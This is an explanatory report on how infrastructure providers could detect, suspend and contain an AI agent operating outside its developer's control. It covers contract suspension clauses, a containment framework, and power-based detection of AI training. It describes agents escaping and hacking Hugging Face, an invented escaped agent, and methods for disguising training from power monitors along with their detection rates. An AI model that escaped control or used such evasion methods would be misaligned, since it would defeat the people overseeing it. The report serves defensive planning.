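# Private infrastructure providers as first responders in AI emergencies

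## Who the infrastructure providers are and what they can switch off

An infrastructure provider is a company that supplies computing, hosting, traffic delivery, domain names or chips to others without running their applications. An AI system on the internet usually depends on several such companies, and most of them can withdraw what they supply. They may therefore have a role in an AI emergency, in which an AI system is causing or about to cause serious harm and its developer or operator is not stopping it in time. The developer is the organization that built the system, and the operator is whoever runs it, which may be another company or a private person.

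Providers can suspend a customer's service, which is reversible and preserves the account and data, or terminate the contract, after which they may delete the data. Under its customer agreement, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, may suspend a customer "immediately upon notice" if it reasonably determines that the customer's use poses a security risk to the service or to any third party. To terminate without giving a reason, AWS must give 30 days' notice and then leave the customer's data in place for another 30 days. It does not promise to keep the data if it terminates for cause. The difference matters in an emergency because a provider can reverse a mistaken suspension, though it can't restore the hours of lost service, and the preserved data may later help investigators work out what the AI system did.

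### The layers, from chips to domain names

The chain starts with the chip maker, which designs the processors that AI systems run on. Most of these are graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many simple calculations at the same time. If a chip maker stops supplying a customer, the chips it has already sold generally keep working, but the customer loses new deliveries, software updates and repairs. Switching to another make is slow because engineers must adapt programs written for one company's chips. Customers do have some choice, since Google now sells its own AI chips to other data-center operators, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026).

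A data center is a building that houses computers and gives them power, cooling and fast network connections. Some cloud companies own their data centers and others rent space in them. An operator can quickly stop every machine in the building by cutting the power, but this affects everyone using those machines. Moving or buying hardware to replace a data center takes weeks at best, although a cloud company with several sites can restart a customer's programs elsewhere from stored copies.

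Building at this scale is so expensive that AI developers often rent instead, as Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) point out in *Governing Through the Cloud*. A cloud company rents out computers over the internet, and the customer decides what to run on them. In the third quarter of 2026, AWS had 26 percent of this market, Microsoft 19 percent and Google 16 percent, according to Synergy Research Group figures reported by Haranas (2026) in *Cloud Market Share Q3*. Younger companies known as neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, Crusoe and Nebius, mainly rent out GPUs.

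When a cloud company withdraws service, the customer's workload stops. A workload is the programs a customer runs on rented computers, together with the machines, storage and network connections they use. A customer that has kept copies elsewhere may be running again at a rival within hours, if the rival has machines free. Other customers need much longer. Rackspace decided to close Rackspace Spot, a low-cost cloud service, after intruders broke into it on November 17, 2026. It gave customers until December 8, a little under three weeks, to move their data before it ended the remaining workloads, according to TechRadar's *Rackspace forced to shut down Spot cloud platform following security breach* (2026). An AI agent that had prepared copies in advance might need a small fraction of that time.

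Some customers get cloud services through a reseller, which buys them from a cloud company and sells them on under its own terms, with its own billing and support staff. If the reseller withdraws, its customer loses the rented machines, just as if the cloud company had cut it off, and has to find another reseller or sign up with a cloud company directly. Google Cloud lets its resellers suspend their own customers, for instance over unpaid bills, and says it suspends those customers itself only in rare cases, over possible violations of its terms. A suspended customer has to go through the reseller to get service back. AWS bars customers from reselling its services under its standard agreement, and holds them responsible for what their own users do.

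A hosting company runs websites, mail and smaller applications on its servers. Hosting overlaps with cloud service, but a hosting customer typically rents all or part of one server, while a cloud customer can rent hundreds. If the host cuts off service, the site or program on that server goes offline. The customer can load a backup onto another company's server and redirect the domain name to it, often within a day.

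Many sites also use a content delivery network (CDN), a network of servers that stands between a website and its visitors, delivering its pages and absorbing attacks. If the CDN drops a site, the site's own server keeps running, but visitors get an error until the owner points the domain name at that server or at a competing CDN. This may take only minutes, though a server without a CDN is easier to find and attack.

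The last two layers are registrars, which sell domain names to the public, and registries, each of which runs the master database for an ending such as .com. The US company Verisign runs the .com registry. The domain name system translates names into the numerical addresses that computers use to reach each other. When a registrar suspends a name, the name stops leading to the server, but the server keeps running, and anyone who knows its numerical address may still reach it. The customer can buy a different name in minutes. Getting the old name back by moving it to a new registrar is harder, because the first registrar can lock it. If the registry takes the name out of service, changing registrars does not help, and the customer needs a new name.

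The data center, cloud company, reseller and hosting company can halt a program, while the CDN, registrar and registry can only make it harder to reach. That does a lot of damage to a public website but much less to an AI agent that needs no visitors.

### When the provider is also the developer

Some infrastructure providers are also AI developers. Microsoft, Google and Amazon rent out computers and build AI models. Lately, some AI developers have also become cloud providers. Synergy counts SpaceX, which bought the AI developer xAI, as a cloud provider with 3 percent of the market in the third quarter of 2026, and Haranas lists Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, at 2 percent. Synergy's chief analyst told TelecomTV that AI labs have become both partners and competitors of the leading clouds.

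In an emergency, a company that owns both the model and the data center can stop its own system without asking anybody. But nobody outside the company can then switch it off, and if the company was slow to notice a problem as a developer, it may be just as slow as a provider. When a cloud company that also sells AI suspends a rival's suspect workload, the rival may see this as an attack on a competitor. Heim and colleagues saw part of these problems and argued that an AI company should not escape oversight by labelling its computing as internal use.

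### Why a provider may be able to act first

One reason to look beyond the developer in an AI emergency is that the developer may not know about it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI did not know this at the time, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). It had also missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The agents also got into systems belonging to a customer of Modal Labs, which rents out computing power. A provider in Modal's position might notice a problem that the developer has overlooked, though providers can also miss intrusions.

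If an infrastructure provider does notice a problem, it can act quickly. It already has a contract with the customer, and the AWS agreement shows how much such a contract can let the company do on its own judgment. It also controls the infrastructure. A government agency would ordinarily have to identify the right company, establish its own legal authority and, in many cases, obtain a court order, and it would then still have to ask the company's engineers to turn something off.

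The same directness makes mistakes easy. Railway, a company that runs software for other businesses, blamed Google Cloud for wrongly suspending its account and causing a major outage (Hale, 2026, *Google Cloud accused of suspending major customer without any warning*). Railway's customers, who had no part in whatever prompted the suspension, suffered collateral damage.

### Four roles for companies that sell computing power

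Heim and colleagues give the most systematic account of what these firms could do, although they cover only providers of computing power, not registrars or CDNs. They distinguish four roles. As securers, providers protect AI models and data from theft with locks, guards, firewalls and access controls. As record keepers, they hold information on who used how much computing. They already collect much of this information for billing, and investigators can use it to trace an incident to a real person or company. As verifiers, they run checks, such as confirming the customer's identity (a know-your-customer, or KYC, check) or whether a workload is what the customer declared. As enforcers, they restrict or refuse service.

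The paper designed these roles to help governments apply rules to the largest AI developers, and it proposes writing some of the roles into law. Emergency response is a secondary use, but one of the paper's examples of enforcement is disabling an AI system that behaves uncontrollably, like a computer worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine). A provider can also stop only the workload of concern, or reduce the computing available to that workload while it investigates.

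Heim and colleagues rated cutting off an account as highly feasible and already common in 2024. They judged that a provider could not cut off one particular model without looking directly at the customer's code or data, though they thought further technical work might change this. A provider can therefore switch off a machine easily but may not know which machine has the dangerous model on it, so it may be tempted to suspend the whole account.

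Heim and colleagues describe advanced models running on clusters of thousands to tens of thousands of chips, and they want oversight to fall on the few customers who work at that scale. An agent that rents a few hundred chips would look like any of the thousands of other small customers.

### Infrastructure as a target of containment

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) follows the 2026 International AI Safety Report in defining loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. AI emergencies also include events that one phone call to the right company could end.

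His central idea is that responders should aim at what an AI system needs in order to keep running. He names five such dependencies: data centers, networks, autonomous robots, production, and power. The order is roughly that of the collateral damage from shutting each one down, with data centers doing the least. Containment, in his sense, means that the system can no longer operate freely, even if it survives somewhere. He sorts the measures into three classes:

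- Class 0 covers closer monitoring and targeted isolation, up to the disruption of a single data center.
- Class 1 includes shutting down computing clusters or entire cloud regions, and cutting network connections selectively or broadly.
- Class 2 is the emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure such as power, which could harm billions of people and which he reserves for the worst threats and the highest political authority.

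Moving up a class is justified when the damage from the incident is about as large as the damage the measure would do. Gruetzemacher expects the step from Class 0 to Class 1 to be abrupt, because an incident that has spread beyond one data center probably involves agents in many places, and closing two or three sites would not be enough.

He also distinguishes two styles of response. Circuit-breakers, like the rules that halt stock trading in a crash, are automatic and easy to reset. They suit accidents, which end once the systems are disconnected from each other. Escalation is for an AI system that works against the people trying to stop it. Someone authorizes each step, and the step stays in force until responders have verified that the threat is gone, because lifting it too early would let the threat return. A suspension resembles a circuit-breaker because the provider can undo it quickly,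 which is a weakness against a system that has hidden copies of itself.

Private companies own most of the data centers and networks that Class 0 and Class 1 would affect, but Gruetzemacher mostly has public authorities in mind, and he says that preparing for escalation needs authorization at the level of national security. He does not discuss what a firm should do in the hours before any authority has decided. His framework also leaves out verification and detection, and detection is the first problem a private provider would face. He acknowledges that the framework does not cover international coordination, and he warns that Class 1 works only if the system depends on infrastructure that the authorities can reach.

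### An invented case

In this invented case, an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out tasks without step-by-step instructions, is operating outside its developer's control. It has rented 200 GPUs through a reseller, in a US cloud company's Frankfurt data center. It coordinates its work through a server that is behind a content delivery network (CDN) and uses a .com domain name. A firm that supplies software to hospitals uses the same reseller account.

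The agent is probably in what Gruetzemacher calls the self-exfiltration window, a short phase in which a system has escaped but still depends on computers that responders can identify. Acting early would help a great deal. The obstacles are mostly about knowledge and authority.

Each provider sees only part of the agent's operation, and no part looks alarming alone. The cloud company sees 200 busy GPUs on an account in the reseller's name. The reseller has a customer's name and a means of payment, either of which could be false. The CDN sees traffic to a server, and the registrar has whatever the buyer of the domain name typed into a form.

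The cloud company has a contract with the reseller but not with the agent or the hospital-software firm. The reseller could cut off the agent without affecting its other customers, if it can tell which machines the agent is using and someone there responds when contacted. If the CDN or the registrar acts first, the agent loses its meeting point and learns that somebody has noticed it, but the GPUs keep running.

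A shutdown could harm customers who have nothing to do with the emergency. Suspending the whole reseller account would stop the agent but might also take hospital software offline. The 200 GPUs could turn out to belong to a university laboratory with an odd but harmless project.

The machines are in Germany, but the cloud company and the .com registry are American, so it may be unclear whose orders apply. A German authority might order the GPUs shut off at once while a US agency asks the company to leave them running so that US officials can watch where the agent goes next.

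## What cloud and hosting contracts let a provider suspend, and how fast

A cloud company's power to switch off a customer's machines comes mainly from the contract the customer accepted when signing up. The published standard contracts of AWS, Google and Microsoft each list the grounds for suspension and include an acceptable use policy, which sets out what customers may not do. The wording of these terms determines how sure the provider must be before acting, whether it has to warn the customer first, and how much it may switch off.

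### Grounds for suspension

AWS gives itself the widest grounds of the three. Its customer agreement of June 1, 2026 lets it suspend service when a customer's use poses a security risk to AWS or third parties, could harm another customer's systems, could expose anyone to legal liability or could be fraudulent. AWS can also suspend service for a material (serious) breach of the agreement or for unpaid bills. Any one of these grounds is enough, and because several cover what "could" happen, AWS does not have to wait for damage.

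Under the cloud terms it issued on October 13, 2025, Google asks a customer who breaks the acceptable use policy to fix the problem, and may suspend service if the customer has not done so within 24 hours (Google, 2025). Google can suspend immediately if it reasonably believes this is needed to protect its services, its infrastructure or other customers, or to comply with the law. It can also do so if it suspects that an outsider has gained access to the service, or if the customer has broken any of the restrictions listed in the contract.

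That last ground is broad because the list of restrictions includes a ban on violating the acceptable use policy. Read literally, it lets Google suspend immediately for any violation of that policy. The immediate power applies "notwithstanding" the slower procedure, which favors Google, though a customer could object that this reading makes the 24-hour period pointless. Google tells customers in its help pages that it may suspend a project without warning if a violation creates an emergency security issue. A September 2026 revision of the terms left both procedures unchanged, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms.

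The Microsoft Online Subscription Agreement on the Azure website, dated March 2019, allows suspension when it is reasonably needed to prevent unauthorized access to customer data, when the customer violates the acceptable use policy or other terms, and in a few commercial situations such as non-payment. It has no general provision for suspension over risks to third parties. The Microsoft Cloud Agreement posted by the reseller Summit 7 allows suspension only during a violation of the acceptable use policy or when a customer fails to respond to an infringement claim.

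Smaller sellers of AI computing may reserve much more freedom to cut off customers. Cerebras, which makes AI chips and sells access to them, reserves the right to discontinue an account "for any reason or no reason at all", according to a passage quoted by ConductAtlas. A company with that clause would not need to work out whether an AI agent had met a condition for suspension.

### Who decides, and how sure they must be

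Under all of these contracts, the provider can decide to suspend a customer without prior approval from a court or regulator. AWS must "reasonably determine" that it has grounds for suspension. An earlier version of its contract, preserved by ConductAtlas, required only that AWS "determine" this, and allowed suspension for any breach, while the current version requires a material breach. The newer wording lets customers argue that a sensible company with the same information would have reached a different conclusion. This is still a modest requirement, because AWS can meet it even if its conclusion turns out to be wrong.

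Google and Microsoft apply this kind of test to only some of their grounds for suspension. Google may suspend if it "reasonably believes" that other customers need protection, but the ground for breach of the restrictions requires an actual breach. Microsoft's ground for acceptable use violations also requires an actual violation. If no breach or violation occurred, the provider had no right to suspend on that ground, even if its suspicion was reasonable.

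Company practice may require less evidence than the contract does. Microsoft's *Online transaction risk management guide*, written for partner firms that sell its services, describes enforcement against activity that Microsoft confirms or suspects violates the policy. In an emergency, a provider with incomplete evidence would do better to rely on a ground for suspension that requires only a reasonable belief.

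The contracts also differ on what the provider may look at before deciding whether to suspend a customer. Google's contract lets it review a customer's applications and data when it investigates a possible violation of its acceptable use policy. AWS promises not to access customers' content except as necessary to run the services or comply with the law. An AWS engineer might therefore have to judge an AI agent by its network traffic and billing records, unless examining the content counted as necessary to run the services.

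A customer can dispute a suspension, but this takes time. A US customer of AWS has to send a letter to AWS's registered agent and then go to private arbitration. A customer with a German account contracts with AWS's Luxembourg company and can go to the courts there. The applicable law depends on the country of the account, not on where the machines are.

### Notice, scope and the return of service

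AWS has to notify a customer when it suspends service, but it can cut off service in the same minute it sends the notice. It can give notice by email, and the notice takes effect when AWS sends it, whether or not the customer receives it.

AWS gives customers longer to deal with what it calls prohibited content, such as material it reasonably believes is illegal or violates its acceptable use policy. Under its Service Terms, AWS notifies the customer, who ordinarily has two business days to remove the content. The Service Terms prevail where they conflict with the main agreement. A provider that treated an escaped AI model's files as prohibited content might therefore have to wait, so it would be safer to rely on the security risk as its ground for suspension.

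| Text and date | Main grounds | Standard | Notice | Scope | Return of service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Customer Agreement, June 1, 2026 | Security risk, possible harm to other customers, possible liability or fraud, material breach | "if we reasonably determine" | "immediately upon notice" | "any portion or all of the Services" | No promise to restore |
| Google Cloud Terms, October 13, 2025 | Protection of Google or its customers, suspected intrusion, legal requirement, breach of restrictions | "reasonably believes" for protection and legal requirements | None for immediate grounds; otherwise "within 24 hours" to correct a violation | "all or part" | "when the circumstances giving rise to the Suspension have been resolved" |
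| Microsoft Online Subscription Agreement, March 2019 | Unauthorized access to customer data, breach of acceptable use policy or other terms, non-payment | "reasonably needed" for data access | Before suspension, unless Microsoft reasonably believes it must "suspend immediately" | "minimum necessary part" | "only while the condition or need exists" |

Microsoft's clause limits the scope of a suspension the most, because it requires the company to suspend only what it needs to. The clause's protections do not cover free trials and similar limited offers, which Microsoft may suspend immediately and without notice.

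A provider can promise to restore service without committing to how quickly it will check that the problem is over. Google usually replies to appeals from suspended customers within two business days, but their machines are off while they wait. Google's *Project suspension guidelines* explain that suspending a project, a customer's self-contained group of cloud resources, shuts down its existing workloads. The owner may also lose the access needed to fix the problem. In *Urgent*, a post on Google's security forum, vince5959 (2026) complained that Google had suspended a project because someone had hijacked it, and that the suspension prevented the owner from canceling the stolen keys. This is one customer's unverified account, but any lockout could cause the same difficulty.

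### Why termination is slower

Before terminating a contract, a provider usually has to give the customer time to fix the problem, called a cure period. Google's October 2025 terms gave customers 30 days to cure a material breach. According to ConductAtlas, the September 2026 revision lets Google terminate immediately if it reasonably determines that a customer's breach cannot be cured. AWS has a similar power, and can also terminate immediately to comply with the law or with "requests of governmental entities", wording broad enough to include an informal request from an official.

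A provider rarely needs to terminate an account or delete its data to stop an escaped agent, since suspension already stops the machines. The time investigators have to copy the customer's files after suspension varies widely. Microsoft may end the subscription and delete the data if the customer has not fully dealt with the problem within 60 days of suspension. Google marks a project for deletion after nine months of suspension and deletes it about 30 days later. AWS may terminate after 30 days of suspension if the problem remains.

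### Can a provider suspend an agent that has harmed nobody?

Suppose the agent in the hypothetical case has so far only rented, paid for and run on its 200 GPUs. If the cloud company's contract used AWS's wording, the company could argue that an AI system outside its developer's control is already a security risk to third parties. That argument would be strong if the developer had reported the escape, but weak if the company had noticed only unusually heavy GPU use. Suspension would be easier to justify if the agent had used a false name or a stolen credit card, because possible fraud is a separate ground for suspension.

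The agent might also be in breach just by being the customer. Anyone who accepts AWS's agreement represents that they are "lawfully able to enter into contracts", and an AI agent is not a legal person. But in the invented case the agent accepted the reseller's terms, so this matters only if the reseller's contract has a similar clause. To act on it, the reseller would also have to know there was no human behind the account.

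Google's wording would be harder to apply, because its power to protect others covers only its own services, its other customers and their users. If an agent had not threatened any of them, Google would have to look for a breach of its acceptable use policy, which prohibits using its cloud to violate other people's legal rights or for any unlawful or fraudulent purpose. Running a developer's private model without permission probably violates the developer's rights, but the same is not true of a model that the developer has released for anyone to download. Under its 2019 agreement, Microsoft would similarly need a threat to customer data or a breach of its rules, so it might have no clear ground for suspension if a worrying agent threatened no customer and broke no rule.

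### Harm to a third party

If the agent breaks into the computers of a university that has no connection with the cloud company, AWS's wording clearly allows suspension, because the clause covers risks to "any third party".

Google's policy bans unauthorized access to Google's own services but has no separate ban on breaking into other people's systems. The company would rely on its general bans on illegal activity and on violating others' rights, which an intrusion would almost certainly breach. It would then have to choose between giving the customer 24 hours to correct the violation and suspending at once for breach of the restrictions. Waiting a day would be a serious mistake, since the agent could copy itself to another provider in that time. Immediate suspension requires an actual breach, but evidence of an intrusion should normally be enough to establish one.

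Microsoft's terms would let it suspend service only if the intrusion violated the acceptable use policy, and it could skip notice if it reasonably believed it had to act immediately.

### The reseller's other customers

Under AWS's wording, the company could suspend "any portion or all" of the reseller's account, which the agent in the invented case shares with the hospital-software firm. The word "reasonably" applies to whether a ground for suspension exists, and the clause does not separately require the company to switch off as little as possible. The contract would therefore let the company take the hospital software offline even if it could have isolated the agent's machines instead.

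Whom a suspension affects depends largely on how the reseller has organized its accounts. AWS defines an end user as someone who uses its services under another customer's account, and excludes people who use their own AWS accounts. If the reseller had given each customer a separate account, AWS could suspend the agent's account and leave the hospital firm's running.

Google's system has a similar division. Suspending a project stops the workloads in that project, while suspending a billing account stops everything attached to it. If the agent and the hospital firm had separate projects but shared a billing account, suspending that account to stop the agent would also stop the hospital firm's workloads. Google tells customers that it tries to avoid affecting their critical work when it intervenes, but its terms do not oblige it to.

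Contracts written for resellers add other rules. A clause reproduced in Law Insider's *AWS Services Interruption Sample Clauses* lets AWS suspend the accounts that a reseller's customer uses. AWS notifies only the reseller, which must then tell the customer, so the hospital firm might find out from its own users that its software was down. A clause on emergencies on Google's network, in Law Insider's *Common use of Emergency Security Issues Clause in Contracts*, limits suspension to the offending customer account, application or project and to "the minimum extent required". Law Insider collects clauses from many contracts, so these examples show what some resellers have agreed to, and other resellers may have different terms.

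Google also has a direct contract with many end customers. Its standard terms apply to customers who buy through an independent reseller, unless they fall into an exempt category. In July 2026 Google clarified its partner terms on dealing with potential abuse by "non-TOS customers", apparently those who have not accepted its terms of service.

A reseller's own suspension tool may not stop machines that are already running. When a reseller suspends a customer's billing subaccount on Google Cloud, the customer can't create new virtual machines (software-based computers that share physical hardware) but can still use and change existing ones. If the invented agent were on Google Cloud, its 200 GPUs would keep running. To stop them, the reseller would have to use a stronger measure, such as disabling billing for the agent's project, which ordinarily stops paid services.

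AWS requires account holders who learn that an end user has caused a breach of the agreement to "immediately suspend" that user's access. Resellers work under different terms, but a similar duty in those terms would oblige them to cut off the agent. By contrast, the suspension clauses in the AWS, Google and Microsoft terms only permit the provider to act.

### Negotiated contracts

Published terms do not bind every customer. If a customer has signed an offline version of Google's terms for the same account, the signed version applies instead. AWS rejects any extra terms that a customer includes in a purchase order or questionnaire, so a customer that wants different suspension rules needs a separate agreement.

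A large company or hospital group might ask for a named contact, a minimum warning period or a promise to suspend only the affected machines. These terms could reduce collateral damage, but a fixed warning period with no exception for emergencies would slow the response to an AI agent that had taken over the customer's account. Signed contracts are usually confidential, so an outside agency planning for an emergency can't assume the public terms apply to the largest customers.

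Governments often have their own purchasing rules. The UK government's Digital Marketplace, where public bodies buy cloud services, includes a copy of Google's October 2025 terms. Public buyers there may therefore start from the same suspension clauses as other customers, though the final contract can change them. Under AWS's public agreement, a US agency must stop using the services if the terms do not meet its needs or if its use would conflict with federal law.

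### Clauses written for AI

Google has added several AI clauses since late 2024, mostly about its own AI products. According to its change log, it added a suspension provision on generative AI safety and abuse in October 2024. The provision lets Google record a customer's prompts when automated tools detect possible abuse of its generative AI services. These tools would not detect the hypothetical agent, because it runs its own model on rented GPUs and sends no prompts to Google.

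Google added terms for AI agent services in April 2025. According to ConductAtlas (2026), it explicitly extended its use restrictions to "AI Agents" on October 13, 2026. Its acceptable use policy also applies to customers who use such agents, which makes it harder for a customer to argue that the agent, not the customer, broke the rules. But the policy is written for agents that somebody is using, and it gives Google no ground to suspend an agent merely because nobody controls it.

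AWS's suspension clause does not mention AI, even in the June 2026 version, and Microsoft's 2019 agreement predates the current generation of AI agents. In an emergency, providers would therefore rely mostly on older, general language. That language is often sufficient, but it leaves doubt about whether a provider can suspend an agent that has not yet harmed anyone. A short clause allowing suspension when a provider reasonably believes an AI system is operating outside its operator's control would remove that doubt. AWS, Google and Microsoft could each add one without asking customers to sign again. AWS's changes take effect when it posts them, Google's material changes to its cloud platform terms normally take effect after 30 days, and Microsoft's new terms apply when a subscription renews.

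### Whether contract law slows the response

Contract law does little to stop a provider from suspending an agent once it has good evidence that the agent is attacking someone. Under the standard AWS, Google and Microsoft terms, the provider could suspend the agent within minutes of deciding to. Caps on damages also make a mistaken suspension less expensive for the provider, although customers can still sue, as the social network Parler did after AWS suspended it in 2021.

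The contracts are harder to apply when the evidence is thin or the agent has not yet done anything prohibited. They also do little to make a reluctant provider act. AWS's agreement, for instance, generally gives outsiders no rights, so the university in the example could report the attack and ask AWS to stop it, but could not use the agreement to force AWS to act.

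## How a cloud provider finds and isolates one customer's workload

A cloud provider's right to suspend customers is of little use until it knows which one to suspend. Providers don't normally look inside their customers' machines, because they promise not to and because encryption often prevents it. They rely on the records they keep for billing, maintenance and fraud prevention, and on reports from outsiders. They can often use these to find the account behind an attack, but it is much harder to recognize that the customer is an AI system that nobody controls.

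### What a provider can see without reading customer data

Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers in 2023 and 2024 and studied the privacy policies of large and small providers to find out what they record. The table below applies the findings to the invented case of the escaped agent.

| Records | What they would show in the invented case | Could the customer falsify them? |
|---|---|---|
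| Names, addresses, card details, devices, times and places of access | The reseller's details; the agent's own details, true or false, would be in the reseller's files | Often |
| Type of hardware and hours rented | 200 GPUs in Frankfurt, running day and night | Hardly at all, since the provider does the measuring |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Whether the GPUs are working together on one task | Only by changing the program, probably at a cost in speed |
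| How busy each chip and its memory are (some providers only) | Whether the load is steady or varies from minute to minute | As above |
| Code, data and settings | Nothing, since providers do not normally collect them | Not applicable |

A provider can use a customer's hardware and hours to calculate the most computing that customer could have done, a method Heim and colleagues call compute accounting. This would not draw attention to the invented agent. A US executive order temporarily required developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single calculations), according to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026). The paper gives the peak speed of the NVIDIA A100, an older AI chip, as 312 trillion operations a second in a number format common in AI work. At that speed, 200 chips would need about 50 years to reach the threshold.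 Newer chips are several times faster but would still take years.

A provider can also see which outside addresses a machine exchanges data with, and how much data it exchanges. In the invented case, the agent's coordinating server is behind a CDN, so the provider would see connections to the CDN's addresses, which thousands of harmless websites share.

In the simplest KYC check, the provider confirms an email address and a payment card, both of which a criminal can buy. A stricter provider asks for identity documents or company records. For the riskiest customers, Heim and colleagues suggest copying the "enhanced due diligence" of banks, which may commission intelligence reports on a customer or its ultimate owner. They also suggest asking large customers what they will use the machines for and checking whether the pattern of use fits the answer. Some governments have considered making KYC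 checks compulsory.

No provider could afford an intelligence report on everyone who rents a few hundred GPUs. In the invented case, the reseller would check the agent's identity, not the cloud company. A check at sign-up also doesn't help when somebody takes over an account later. According to OpenAI's technical report on the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents used real people's accounts whose access credentials anyone could find on the internet. Even a perfect identity check on those account holders would have found nothing wrong.

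Cloud providers often learn that an ordinary-looking machine is harming someone through complaints from outsiders, usually called abuse reports. The victim of an intrusion finds an unfamiliar IP address in its logs, looks up which company the address belongs to and writes to that company. The provider then checks which customer was using the address. It needs the exact time of the activity because cloud addresses pass quickly from one customer to the next. The provider still has to check the complaint against its own records, since it may be mistaken or malicious, and even an accurate one may lead to a customer whose machine the attacker has hijacked.

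### Microsoft's decision on an Israeli military unit

Microsoft did this kind of checking in 2025, though more slowly than an emergency would allow. On August 6 the *Guardian*, *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* reported that Israeli military intelligence was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud, to store and analyze vast numbers of intercepted Palestinian phone calls. Microsoft began a review. In late September it disabled a set of cloud and AI services used by a unit within Israel's defense ministry, according to TRT World's *Microsoft disables Israeli defence ministry's use of its cloud, AI services*. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said the company had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

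A provider's business records normally contain both of these facts, since it charges for storage by quantity and location. Microsoft could therefore confirm them without listening to any recordings. But it had not acted on those records earlier, although the system had been running since 2022 and Microsoft employees had helped build its security, according to the journalists. Microsoft began its review only after an outside allegation, then took about seven weeks to reach a decision about a customer whose identity was never in doubt.

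JNS's *Microsoft said to probe Israel office's defense ties*, citing the Israeli business daily *Globes*, reported that some Israeli defense systems had since moved to Amazon and Google. *After the Storm around the IDF and 8200* (Edelson, 2026), a Hebrew article on the news site ynet, reported that in June 2026 Microsoft announced stricter human-rights checks on its contracts with security bodies and new channels for employees to report concerns. Such checks go beyond basic KYC because they cover what a known customer intends to do with the service.

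### What a provider cannot see

Customers commonly encrypt their stored files and network traffic. Some also use confidential computing, in which the processor keeps data encrypted in memory while a program is working on it, so that even the company running the machine cannot read it. If the invented agent had rented such machines, the cloud company could still count the GPU hours, measure the power, see the outside connections and switch everything off. But it could not find out what the agent was doing, and a copy of the memory would be useless to investigators. Heim and colleagues think the same technology might eventually let customers prove certain facts about a workload, such as what kind of data it uses, without revealing anything else. That would help with honest customers, but an escaped agent would have no reason to provide such proof.

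Providers also know little about their customers' customers, even when no reseller is involved. When a customer runs an application for the public, the provider can see the application and the machines it runs on, but doesn't know which people or programs are using it. Sometimes the customer doesn't know either.

The provider usually can't see what a computation is for, either. In the invented case, 200 busy GPUs with many outgoing connections could belong to a chatbot company or to a firm that collects web pages for a search engine. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, add that a single actor could spread its work over many customer accounts, at the same time or one after another, so that each account would look small and ordinary.

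### Telling AI training from inference

Researchers have made more progress on the narrower question of whether a machine is training an AI model or running a finished one to produce answers, which is called inference. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

When many GPUs train one model, they calculate at the same time and then pause to exchange results, so their power use rises and falls together, typically about once a second. Inference requests arrive at different moments, which evens out the total. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of cloud data centers in which training left about 3 percent of power capacity spare for additional servers, because all the GPUs peak together, while inference left about 21 percent. Numerical precision is a less useful clue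 for telling the two apart. Engineers once expected training to need more precise numbers than inference, but Scher and Thiergart point out that developers have trained large models in low-precision formats too.

In an earlier experiment described by Heim and colleagues, a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, identified the type of AI model with 95 percent accuracy after training on data from more than 3,000 workloads. Heim and colleagues doubted that it would do as well in a commercial data center, because the researchers had mostly run the workloads themselves, with standard software on a few kinds of hardware. They also thought a 5 percent error rate might be too high if each error meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

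Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the electricity drawn by one NVIDIA H200 GPU. They clamped a probe around its power cables and made 930 five-second recordings while it trained and ran 17 language models and went through 25 kinds of non-AI activity, including sitting idle. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI activity with 97 percent accuracy, even on models that were new to it. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in power when the GPU updated the model's weights, because memory speed, not calculation, limits that step.

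Gargiulo and Kulp disguised training as inference in four ways, each of which slowed the training by between 28 and 69 percent. They tested a detector on each disguise after training it only on the other three. It caught at least 99 percent of cases for three of the disguises, but only 48 to 88 percent for the fourth, which hid a small amount of training among ordinary inference. Adding a rule to detect the dip in power raised this to at least 98 percent. Gargiulo and Kulp compare their results with those of Rahman and Tajdari, who used the readings that GPUs report about themselves once a second. That method was right 98.2 percent of the time on average across 20 kinds of disguise, but only 42.6 percent of the time on the hardest.

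A probe on every GPU would be impractical for most inspectors, so Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, studied what a single meter for a whole data center could detect. Their program looks for the once-a-second rhythm of training and follows it as it speeds up and slows down, which happens in real training runs when a chip overheats or a network link becomes congested. It caught at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent for each five-minute recording, which would mean almost three false alarms a day at a single site monitored around the clock. For day-long monitoring, they used a much stricter false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per run and still caught at least 87 percent of runs that used the best disguise they could find. In small-scale tests, that disguise required roughly two to almost four times as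 much computing to train an equally good model.

These results come entirely from simulated data, and the meter detects a rhythm, which other kinds of work may share. Power readings are also a poor guide to how much computing a customer has done. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues imagine an operator who declares some work and secretly does more. The energy used can't rule out any hidden work that fits within this limit:

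hidden operations ≤ (uncertainty in the energy cost of the declared work + uncertainty in the energy used for cooling and other overhead) ÷ lowest possible energy cost of one hidden operation

The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. Suppose the declared work takes up half the machine's time. The operator could use the other half for calculations in a less precise number format that runs twice as fast, and so hide as many operations as the machine could have done in the whole period at the declared precision. In the worst case in an analysis based on measurements from A100 chips, a power reading could not exclude hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's full declared capacity. A schedule designed to use the same energy as honest work hid at least 0.41 times that capacity. The limit on hidden work fell to 0.059 times capacity only when the inspector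 had much more information, including the ability to rerun the declared work.

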